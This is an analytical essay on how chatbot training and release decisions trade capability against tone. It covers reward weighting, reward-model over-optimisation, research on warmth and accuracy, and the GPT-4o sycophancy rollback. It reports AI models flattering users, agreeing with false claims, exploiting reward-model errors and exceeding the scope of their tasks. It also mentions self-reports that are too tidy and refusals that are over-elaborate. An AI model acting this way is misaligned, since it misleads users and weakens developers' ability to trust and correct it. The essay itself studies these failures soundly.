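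DeepSeek's alternative is on-policy distillation. The model being trained, called the student, writes an answer, and a specialist teacher model supplies probabilities for each next token. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. If the student gives a token a 20% chance and the teacher gives it 40%, training makes that token more likely in that position. This provides a correction at every token, while a reward for a correct answer provides one number for the whole text.

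Yang and colleagues used distillation to repair losses within a single pipeline. Their maths teacher was an earlier version of the student, taken from just after fine-tuning on examples. Distillation from this and two other teachers raised the score on Arena-Hard's difficult prompts from 71.5% to 85.5% in 52 steps, while ordinary preference tuning reached 80.7% in 160. The comparison favours distillation because one of the teachers had already been through preference tuning, which the 52 steps don't include. The Qwen team's comparison on an 8-billion-parameter model has a similar problem. Distillation raised the AIME 2024 score from 55.0% to 74.4% with about 1,800 hours of processor time, while reinforcement learning reached 67.6% with 17,920, but distillation first required training the larger teacher.

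Choosing preference data carefully may prevent much of the capability loss from preference tuning. In Amazon's first attempts, one unfiltered set of prompts noticeably harmed coding and instruction following, and another harmed scientific reasoning. After the team removed faulty examples from the first set, the final run changed the monitored benchmark scores by at most 1.3 points.

### Mixing rewards

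A developer who trains for several qualities at once has to decide how much each one counts. These weights determine, for example, whether training favors an answer that scores 1.0 for correctness and 0.4 for being liked or one that scores 0.6 and 0.9.

| Weights (correctness, liking) | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.7 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.82 | 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.69 |
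| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.70 | 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.75 |

A wins with the first weights and B with the second. The two tie when correctness counts for about 56% of the total, so a small change in the weights near that point reverses which one the model learns to prefer.

The balance can also shift without anyone lowering the weight on correctness. Suppose the developer keeps the weights at 0.7 and 0.3 but adds a third reward, based on users' thumbs-up ratings, with a weight of 0.3. If the ratings also give A 0.4 and B 0.9, A's total rises to 0.94 and B's to 0.96, so B now scores higher. Something similar probably happened in April 2025, when OpenAI added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to GPT-4o's training. The company believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial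 when tested alone.

### Over-optimising a preference reward

In practice, the liking score, which the example has so far treated as accurate, is usually a reward model's prediction, and training favours the answers with the highest predictions. Some of those answers are good, but others score highly because the reward model overrates them. As training continues, the overrated answers can become more common. Over-optimisation occurs when the predicted score keeps rising while people's real opinion of the answers levels off or falls.

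A heavy weight on correctness does not always prevent this. Chang and colleagues point out that scores from a Bradley–Terry reward model have no upper limit. Suppose training produces answer C, which scores only 0.5 for correctness but has a predicted liking of 1.6 because it is full of praise that the reward model overrates. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, its total is 0.83, just enough to beat A. If the developer capped the liking score at 1.0, C would get 0.65 and lose. But a cap can't correct the prediction, so the model would still learn to choose praise among equally correct answers.

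Developers therefore also limit the training itself. DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 steps, and Amazon subtracted points for excessive length. For DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek replaced the usual reward model with one that reasons about a rubric before scoring. The same network is trained to both write and judge the answers. DeepSeek says that this makes the scores very robust and requires few human labels, but a model that grades itself may overlook the same flaws when judging as it does when writing.

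Detecting over-optimisation requires an independent measure. During preference tuning, Chang and colleagues tracked scores on Arena-Hard prompts that were not in the training data, but those scores came from the same reward model. This check could show that the model had memorised its training prompts, but not that it was exploiting the reward model's errors. The later rise in Arena-Hard win rates is better evidence of real improvement because a different model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged the answers. A blind comparison by people would be stronger evidence still, since two model judges can share biases.

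## Whether a warmer tone costs accuracy

Developers often train chatbots to sound friendly, assuming this won't make them less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) tested this assumption in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* and found that warmer models made more factual errors. *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026). In October 2026, a second group replied that the training data explained much of the drop in reliability.

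### Five models trained to be warmer

Ibrahim and colleagues took 1,617 conversations from ShareGPT, a public collection of users' chats with ChatGPT. They told GPT-4o to rewrite the 3,667 replies in the voice of a close friend and keep every fact unchanged. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations: Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, Mistral Small, Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-4o. Human raters confirmed that the new versions sounded warmer.

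Each model answered 500 questions from each of three tests: TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and MedQA (medical exam questions, reworded as if a user were asking about a relative). A fourth test, Disinfo, had 125 questions about conspiracy theories and other false claims. GPT-4o marked the answers, and the researchers checked a sample of its marks against human marks.

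Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on Disinfo and 4.9 on TriviaQA. None of these averages reaches the 10 to 30 points reported in the abstract, so that range must describe particular models under harder conditions. The overall average rise was 7.4 points, which is still large for models that started with error rates of 4% to 35%, depending on the test.

Some of the warm answers were vague rather than plainly false. A summary by the Oxford Internet Institute (2026), where the researchers work, gives the example of a hoax that coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models reject it, but a warm one might call coughing "an interesting response when someone is experiencing a heart attack".

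### Sad users and mistaken users

The researchers also added sentences to the questions. Some expressed a feeling, some flattered the model, and some suggested a wrong answer, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London."

| Question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 7.4 |
| User is sad | 11.9 |
| User admires or defers to the model | 5.2 |
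| User suggests a wrong answer | 11.0 |
| User suggests a wrong answer and expresses an emotion | 12.1 |

The accuracy gap between warm and original models widened by 60% when users expressed sadness, while anger and happiness made no clear difference. A company whose chatbot comforts people should test it on messages from upset users, because ordinary benchmarks contain only questions without emotional content.

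The 11-point increase in errors with mistaken users overstates how much sycophancy the training added. In the same analysis, the warm models' error rate was also 6.8 points higher when nobody suggested an answer, so only about 4 of the 11 points come from warm models being easier to mislead.

### Why a same-data control matters

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's skills whatever the tone of the training data, so comparing a warm model with its original version doesn't isolate the effect of warmth. Suppose a model gets 20% of questions wrong before fine-tuning and 28% wrong after training on warm replies. If a second copy, trained on the same conversations without the warmth, gets 25% wrong, then warmth accounts for only 3 of the 8 percentage points of added error.

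Ibrahim and colleagues found little loss of general ability in the warm models, which did about as well as the originals on MMLU and on GSM8K, a test of school maths problems. The exception was Llama-8B, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The warm models also gave shorter answers, but adjusting for length reduced the average rise in errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

Their most important control was a set of cold models, trained on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be direct and unemotional. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The 2025 version had this control for Qwen-32B and Llama-70B, and the *Nature* version added GPT-4o. Across all three, the cold models made significantly fewer errors than the warm ones in 79% of conditions.

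If the conversations themselves had done the damage, the cold models should have become less accurate too. This is good evidence that the style of the replies mattered, particularly because GPT-4o had rewritten both sets. But the cold models aren't a neutral comparison. Training a model to be direct may improve its answers, as seems to have happened with Llama-70B, and that improvement could hide damage from the conversations. The GPT-4o comparison is also less even than the other two. The researchers trained the cold version at a lower learning rate (0.1 on OpenAI's scale, against 0.25 for the warm one) because cold training was unstable at higher rates, so the cold model had less opportunity to get worse.

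### The reply: training without the tone change

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) added the missing neutral control in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They rebuilt the ShareGPT data on a larger scale, with three versions of 15,870 conversations. The first kept ChatGPT's original replies, and the second rewrote them all in a warm tone. The third matched the tone to the request: direct for facts and code, firm for mistaken users, professional for medical and legal questions, and warm for personal troubles.

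They trained three models with about 8 billion parameters on each version. The table shows scores on GSM8K, TruthfulQA and MASK. MASK measures whether a model stays honest when a prompt pushes it to lie, for example by requesting an article that proves the moon landing was a hoax.

| Test | Model | Before training | Original replies | Warm | Matched tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 39% | 25% | 41% | 30% |
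| | Qwen3-8B | 83% | 84% | 80% | 91% |
| | DeepSeek-R1 8B | 82% | 55% | 59% | 65% |
| TruthfulQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 65% | 65% | 68% |
| | Qwen3-8B | 82% | 73% | 76% | 75% |
| | DeepSeek-R1 8B | 73% | 70% | 71% | 71% |
| MASK | Llama-3.1-8B | 50% | 34% | 42% | 70% |
| | Qwen3-8B | 31% | 63% | 65% | 68% |
| | DeepSeek-R1 8B | 68% | 42% | 57% | 72% |

The original replies often lowered scores as much as the warm ones, or more. Across 30 comparisons (ten tests on three models, leaving out a test of empathy), the warm version scored higher in 16, lower in 11 and the same in 3. If warmth were the main cause of the losses, the warm version should have scored lower in most comparisons.

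Shi and colleagues blame distribution shift, a mismatch between a model's training data and its later tasks. ShareGPT consists largely of long conversations, while most of the tests use single questions with definite answers. Training on the conversations may therefore have weakened skills that the tests measure.

### Matching the data and the tone to the task

To test this explanation, Shi and colleagues built a second training set of 4,803 examples that resembled the tests more closely, including maths problems, medical questions and requests for emotional support. GPT-4o wrote one set of answers in a warm tone throughout and another in a tone suited to each task.

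Most of the losses were smaller than with the ShareGPT data. The DeepSeek model's GSM8K score had fallen to between 55% and 65% with that data, but it stayed at 82% with both the warm and the matched answers. Llama's TruthfulQA score stayed at 74% with the warm answers and fell to 71% with the matched ones.

This fits their explanation, but the second set also had less than a third as many examples. Less training usually changes a model less, so the smaller losses could have come from the amount of data instead of its content. The second experiment also had no neutral version, even though the reply had criticised the earlier study for lacking that control.

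Uniform warmth still did badly on MASK.

| Model | Before training | Warm throughout | Matched tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50% | 27% | 42% |
| Qwen3-8B | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 68% | 55% | 62% |

MASK has only 125 items, so the drop for Qwen3 could be chance, but Llama's drop is far too large to be chance. Both versions used the same user prompts, so the prompts can't explain why the warm version did worse on all three models. The difference must come from the answers, but tone may not be the only cause, because an answer that firmly corrects a user also has different content from one that reassures them.

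Matching the tone also had a drawback. After training on ShareGPT, the matched version of Llama scored 3.36 out of 5 for empathy on a counselling test, slightly below the original model's 3.47, while the warm version scored 4.28. A developer of a counselling service might reasonably want a warmer model than the matched version.

### Warm prompts and heavier training

The strongest evidence against blaming only the training data comes from Shi and colleagues' tests of models with different system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. A prompt doesn't change the model's parameters, so it can't erase anything the model learned in training.

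When prompted to give direct, concise answers, Llama-8B scored 74% on TruthfulQA and 55% on MedQA. With the earlier study's warm prompt, its scores fell to 58% and 43%. With a third prompt, which allowed warmth towards upset users but told the model never to agree with incorrect claims, it scored 80% and 61%. The warm prompt lowered GPT-4o-mini's scores by only about 1 point on TruthfulQA and 2 on MedQA. Its TriviaQA score fell by 11 points, but that test required an exact match, so some correct answers may have lost marks for their wording.

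Llama's GSM8K score instead rose from 39% to 65% with the same warm prompt. The test asked for only a number, and Shi and colleagues suggest that the detailed prompt helped the model organise its reasoning. The score evidently depends on how the model approaches the answer as well as on its mathematical ability, so some of the 14 points Llama lost after training on the original replies may not reflect lost skill.

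Shi and colleagues also trained their models more heavily than Ibrahim and colleagues did. Ibrahim and colleagues went through 1,617 conversations twice, while Shi and colleagues went through 15,870 once, which is about five times as much material. Shi and colleagues also used twice the learning rate that Ibrahim and colleagues used for their open models. The good results of the cold models suggest that the heavier training may have caused damage that the lighter training didn't.

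Another weakness of the neutral control is that its replies were ChatGPT's original text, while a model had rewritten the warm ones. If the rewriting also made the replies clearer or corrected mistakes, that would offset some of the accuracy lost to warmth.

The reply also doesn't settle whether warm models are easier to mislead. Its sycophancy test covers philosophy, politics and research opinions, so a model can agree with the user without getting a fact wrong. All three models sided with the user more than 90% of the time before any training, which left little room for warmth to make them worse. In a separate test, emotional sentences did not consistently harm performance more in the warm models than in the originals. But those warm models were trained on the second training set, and the test didn't combine emotional sentences with wrong answers suggested by the user.

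### From small models to deployed ones

Llama-3.1-8B is the only model that both groups fine-tuned, and neither group's results for it can be used to test the other's finding. Ibrahim and colleagues trained cold versions only of models with at least 32 billion parameters, while Shi and colleagues trained neutral versions only of models with about 8 billion. Both findings could therefore be right. Small models may lose skills from almost any fine-tuning on unsuitable data, while larger ones may keep their skills but still become less accurate when trained to be warm.

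Llama-3.1-8B may also be unusually sensitive to tone. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) gave 13 open models agreeable and disagreeable personas and measured how sycophantic they became. The personas affected Llama-3.1-8B much more than they affected OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B.

GPT-4o is the closest model in either study to a large commercial chatbot, but it dates from 2024, and a fine-tuned copy isn't the product most people used. Companies have more elaborate ways to add warmth, and they can reward correct answers in the same training stage, which may prevent some of the accuracy losses. They can also accidentally make a model more flattering by training on votes, since voters slightly favour flattery. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may overstate the risk if few real messages combine personal troubles with factual questions. Their results apply more directly to small companies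 that fine-tune an existing model to act as a companion or counsellor.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

Both titles suggest more than the evidence supports. A uniformly warm style can make a model less accurate, and so can fine-tuning on conversations that don't resemble its later tasks. Nobody has measured how much each contributes to the loss of accuracy in the same model.

Researchers could do so by having one model rewrite the same conversations in neutral, warm and cold tones, then training copies of each test model on each version for the same number of steps. They should use both small and large models and repeat each training run, because the results can vary between runs. The possible causes predict different results:

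| Main cause of lost accuracy | Neutral version | Warm version | Cold version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable conversations | Loses accuracy | Loses about as much | Loses about as much |
| Warmth | Little change | Loses accuracy | Little change |
| Both | Loses some | Loses more | Loses some |

If the neutral version lost accuracy and the cold one didn't, the cold version's directness probably made up for unsuitable data, which would make the cold control in the first study less convincing.

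The researchers could then repeat the experiment with conversations that resemble the tests, keeping the number of examples the same. The questions should include some from sad users and some from users who suggest wrong answers, because the first study found its largest effects with those users. Shi and colleagues trained each of their 8-billion-parameter models on a single graphics processor, so the small-model half of this experiment would need fairly little hardware.

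## How developers weigh scores, user ratings and expert impressions at release

Before release, a new version of a model may score well on benchmarks and win more user votes, while the staff who test it by hand think it has become worse. OpenAI faced this conflict in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It relied on the scores and votes, released the update and withdrew it within days. A week after the release, OpenAI published an unusually detailed account of its review.

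### Four kinds of evidence

OpenAI's review had four parts, each with different blind spots.

| Part of the review | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations: test sets for maths, coding, chat, personality and usefulness | A loss of skill, or a change in any behaviour the tests cover | Behaviour for which nobody has written a test |
| Hands-on testing by experienced model designers | Unexpected changes in tone or character | Rare problems, and problems that appear only after weeks of use |
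| Safety evaluations | Help with dangerous requests; bad answers about suicide or health | Harm to people who ask for nothing dangerous |
| A/B tests, which give a small share of users the new version | What users like and how much they use it | Answers that users like but that are bad for them |

At OpenAI, only the safety evaluations could formally block a launch, and most of them covered direct harm by malicious users. The company also tested for hallucination and deception, but mainly to track progress. In what it calls "vibe checks", testers who knew the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, used a model themselves and judged whether it felt helpful and respectful, which is hard to express as a score.

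An A/B test can precisely measure the wrong thing. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports an OpenAI estimate that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a new version doubled that rate, then in a test with 10,000 users on each version, we would expect about 7 such users on the old version and 14 on the new one, a difference of only 1.5 standard errors. The company would need about 34,000 users on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

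ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, so OpenAI could easily have run a test that large. But its A/B tests recorded thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, none of which would reveal that a user was losing touch with reality. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

### The GPT-4o update

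The April update combined several changes, including the new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Engineers made many candidate versions, each trained slightly differently. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI chose a handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety, then A/B tested them. Users preferred the responses of a version called HH internally and were more likely to return to it daily.

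When developers use an A/B test to choose among about equally capable candidates, one that flatters users more than the others may win for that reason, even if nobody trained for flattery.

Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, tried HH and thought it felt off because it pushed too hard to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly. The published accounts differ on how specific this warning was. OpenAI says that hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Three employees told the *Times* that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if that discussion took place outside the formal review, but then the company had a more specific warning than its account suggests.

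OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI weighed good offline scores and A/B results against the testers' impressions and decided to launch. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users quickly complained of absurd praise. One jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential.

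On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. That version, called GG, dated from late March and was also sycophantic, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in maths, science and coding. Even when fixing the sycophancy, then, OpenAI accepted some of it to preserve capability, though GG was evidently less sycophantic than the version it replaced.

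OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the rollback, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. This can't be the whole explanation, because many users objected within two days. The people who complained in public may also have had different tastes from the average user in the A/B test, so their complaints don't show the test was wrong about that user, who may still have liked HH when OpenAI withdrew it.

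OpenAI then promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on qualitative signals even when A/B tests looked good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned an "alpha" phase in which volunteers would try some models early.

### How much an impression should count

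The testers were right about GPT-4o, but one case can't show how often such impressions are right. Suppose one update in ten has a serious behavioural problem, and testers say something feels off about 80% of the bad updates and 20% of the good ones. Out of 100 updates, they would object to 8 bad ones and 18 good ones. An objection would therefore raise the chance of a serious problem from 10% to about 31%.

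A company that cancelled every such update would mostly cancel good ones, but 31% is easily high enough to justify a few more days of testing. OpenAI could have given the old and new versions the same list of bad business ideas and counted how often each one praised them. This would probably have turned the testers' impression into a measurement before the launch.

### A weighted total or a minimum for each quality

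A developer can combine different kinds of evidence by weighting the score for each quality and adding up the results, or it can set a minimum score for each quality and reject any model that misses one. Suppose a developer gives three candidate models scores out of 100, with weights of 50% for capability, 30% for user ratings and 20% for resistance to sycophancy. The minimums are 75, 65 and 60, respectively.

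| Candidate | Capability | User ratings | Resistance to sycophancy | Weighted total | Meets every minimum? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 85 | 40 | 78.5 | No |
| B | 82 | 75 | 70 | 77.5 | Yes |
| C | 78 | 70 | 85 | 77.0 | Yes |

A has the highest weighted total but falls below at least one of the minimums. B and C meet them all, so the developer still needs a way to choose between the two. If it uses the weighted total, it will release B.

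In a weighted total, strength in one quality can offset weakness in another. With these weights, one extra point for capability offsets a loss of 2.5 points for resistance to sycophancy. That may be reasonable for small differences, but a model with perfect scores for capability and user ratings and zero for resistance to sycophancy would get 80 and beat all three candidates.

Minimums prevent this, but they make the decision sensitive to measurement error near the threshold. If the sycophancy score has a standard error of 3 points, a model whose true score is 63 will fall below the minimum of 60 about 16% of the time. Each added minimum also makes it more likely that a good model will fail by accident. A model with a 95% chance of passing each of ten independent tests has only a 60% chance of passing them all. Developers can reduce the problem by repeating a test when the result is close.

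A minimum score also can't cover a quality that nobody measures. No sycophancy threshold could have stopped HH, because the release process included no sycophancy score. Letting testers block a release partly fills that gap, but it means relying on their judgement.

HH's developers used intelligence and safety scores to decide which candidates reached the A/B test, then gave user preference heavy weight in choosing among them. Developers often set firm minimums for safety. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model even from internal use.

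OpenAI also cancelled the planned October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found that the model did not stay well enough within the scope of its task and what users had authorised, as Riley (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6.2 Astra*. This is good evidence that a behavioural failure can now stop a major release at OpenAI. It is weaker evidence that an unpleasant tone could, because testers can judge far more objectively whether a model exceeded its instructions than whether it was pleasant.

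### Grok 4.1: more popular and more sycophantic

For two weeks in November 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI gave early builds of Grok 4.1 to a growing share of its users without announcing them, and ran blind comparisons with the previous model. Users preferred the new builds 64.78% of the time, according to xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025). That is equivalent to a lead of about 106 points on Arena's rating scale. The announcement doesn't give the number of votes, and the early builds may have differed from the final model.

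xAI had trained Grok 4.1 for style and personality, using other AI models as reward models. It also reported results on EQ-Bench3, in which a model judge scores 45 role-play scenarios for empathy and social skill. Both versions of Grok 4.1 took the top places. But measures of honesty moved in the other direction, as The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* reports from xAI's own model card. Lower is better in this table.

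| Measure | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1, reasoning first | Grok 4.1, immediate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Deception on MASK | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.46 |

The Decoder suggests that pursuing emotional intelligence may have made the model more eager to please. This is plausible, but xAI changed too much between the two models for the comparison to isolate a cause.

Unlike OpenAI in April 2025, xAI had a sycophancy score, and it released the model even though that score had become much worse. It may have judged that the gain in user preference outweighed the increase in sycophancy, or it may have had a minimum standard that 0.23 still met. The published figures fit both explanations, but outsiders could tell which was right if developers published their thresholds along with their scores.

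xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes an attempt to address such problems in training. A language model judges how severe an undesirable behaviour is, and training lowers the reward for answers that show it. A penalty of this kind is still part of a total, so a large enough reward for something else can outweigh it. It makes sycophancy less likely but doesn't replace a minimum standard at release.

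### GPT-5.2: effort went to reasoning and code

Developers also set priorities long before a release review. At a meeting with developers in January 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered a question about users who found GPT-5.2's writing "unwieldy" and "hard to read" compared with GPT-4.5's. "I think we just screwed that up," he replied, according to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*. He said OpenAI had "limited bandwidth" and had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering.

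OpenAI also promoted the two models differently. In February 2025 it presented GPT-4.5 as more natural to talk to and useful for improving writing. Its announcement of GPT-5.2 emphasised spreadsheets, presentations, code and long projects, and mentioned writing only briefly. Someone who relied on ChatGPT for prose could have got worse drafts after upgrading to a more capable model.

### GPT-6.2: high scores and mixed reviews

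When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November 2026, Altman called them very smart but said the company had more work to do on making its models "nice to work with" and would prioritise this in upcoming releases. The statement appears in Mowshowitz (2026), *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a review that also collects benchmark results and user reactions.

Astra scored well on benchmarks. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, it trailed Claude Fable 5.2 at Fable's maximum reasoning setting but tied with it at 62 at the next setting down. The two models also tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points while costing less than a third as much.

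Users were less impressed. In Keverenge (2026), *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*, early testers describe unproductive loops, unfinished assignments and needlessly confusing summaries. One tester reportedly spent days on coding improvements that left a project performing worse. Mowshowitz found most feedback negative and considers the model bad at working out what users want.

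Other early users praised Astra for finding problems that other models missed, for unconventional solutions and for its 3D projects. Basis, a start-up that makes accounting software, said that its average time for long accounting tasks fell by 50%, and by up to 73% for the most complex work. Neither the complaints nor the praise comes from a representative sample, because people are more likely to post about striking failures and companies launching a product are more likely to publicise satisfied customers.

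OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux offered another explanation for the bad reviews, saying he believed some reviewers had missed substantial changes the company made in the last three or four days before launch. He accepted that creative taste and ease of use still needed work. Mowshowitz still found mostly negative feedback ten days after the launch, which suggests that outdated versions don't account for all of it. Late changes also complicate the release review, because any earlier hands-on tests used a different version of the model.

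Astra scored 37.6%, four times the previous best, on a measure of alignment in GDPx, a benchmark that includes healthcare and insurance tasks. Although this seems to contradict the complaints, the score and the complaints may both be accurate. Much of the gain came from asking permission before acting and not leaking personal data, and a model can do both and still misunderstand the assignment.

### Priorities and technical trade-offs

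Altman's two statements are good evidence of priorities but little evidence of whether training for reasoning makes a model worse at writing. A company that neglects writing because its staff are busy with code can fix the problem by giving writing more staff and computing power. This may help less if training on code itself damages prose, and the developer may then have to give up some coding skill.

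Suppose a team spends 80 of its 100 days on coding and the rest on writing, and its model scores 90 for code and 60 for writing. The team then spends another 60 days on writing. If the writing score rises to 80 and code stays at 90, the original weakness came from how the team divided its time. If code falls to 84, there is also a technical trade-off, at least with these methods. Qwen3's small losses in maths and code during broad training are better evidence of such a trade-off than either of Altman's statements. Altman said that even models built for coding should write well, so he evidently doesn't think coding and writing skills are incompatible.

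The statements also don't show what happened in the release reviews. OpenAI may have measured GPT-5.2's writing, found it worse and decided that the gains elsewhere outweighed the decline. It may equally have lacked a test that would have detected it.

"Nice to work with" also covers several different problems. A developer can use tasks with a clear end point to test whether an agent gets stuck in a loop or stops before finishing. Whether a summary is clear depends on the reader, and judgments of creative taste vary even more between readers. If OpenAI treated all of these as matters of personality, it might use preference tuning to try to fix failures that need better training on long tasks.

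Commercial pressure can push developers towards warmth as well as capability. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, was less validating than GPT-4o, and some users said it felt cold. That October, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. An accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Style may also decide more votes as models become more alike in substance, as Prolific found in HUMAINE.

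### How Anthropic and Google report character and tone

In April 2026, Anthropic published staff impressions alongside its test results for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public. Outsiders couldn't try the model themselves, so Anthropic added an experimental "Impressions" section to its system card, the document that describes how a developer tested a model. Staff often described Mythos as the least sycophantic model they had used, though its independence sometimes became overconfidence.

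Mythos's writing was dense and left out context that readers might not have. Some staff found it quick to read, and others found it hard to unpack. Engineers liked that they could leave the model alone for hours on a long task, but some of those who worked with it step by step found it too slow. Its mistakes had also become subtler and took longer to check. A coding benchmark that records only whether the final program works would not capture any of these differences.

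Some of the impressions came from the model itself. Anthropic gave Mythos access to internal discussions about it and asked it to describe its own habits. Different copies gave consistent answers, but they are likely to share misconceptions, and Anthropic warns that Mythos tends to give overly tidy accounts. The observations about emotional conversations are better supported because they matched a clinical psychiatrist's separate assessment.

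Anthropic asks readers to treat staff impressions as illustrations, not as evidence for or against its formal evaluations. This is more cautious than OpenAI's promise to let qualitative concerns block a launch, but the two policies don't necessarily conflict, because Anthropic's advice is about how to read the document, and staff impressions may still influence what the company releases. Anthropic's later system card for Claude Opus 4.8 also discusses qualitative patterns, such as over-elaborate refusals, alongside its safety results.

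Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports a 0.02% improvement over Gemini 3.0 Pro in the tone of refusals, based on an automatic evaluation. If the test marks each refusal as acceptable or not, and about 95% are acceptable, confirming a gain of 0.02 percentage points would take around nine million refusals from each model. The safest reading is that tone didn't change. The evaluation can still check whether new safety training has made refusals preachy or rude, but it doesn't cover the tone of ordinary answers, which make up most of what people read.
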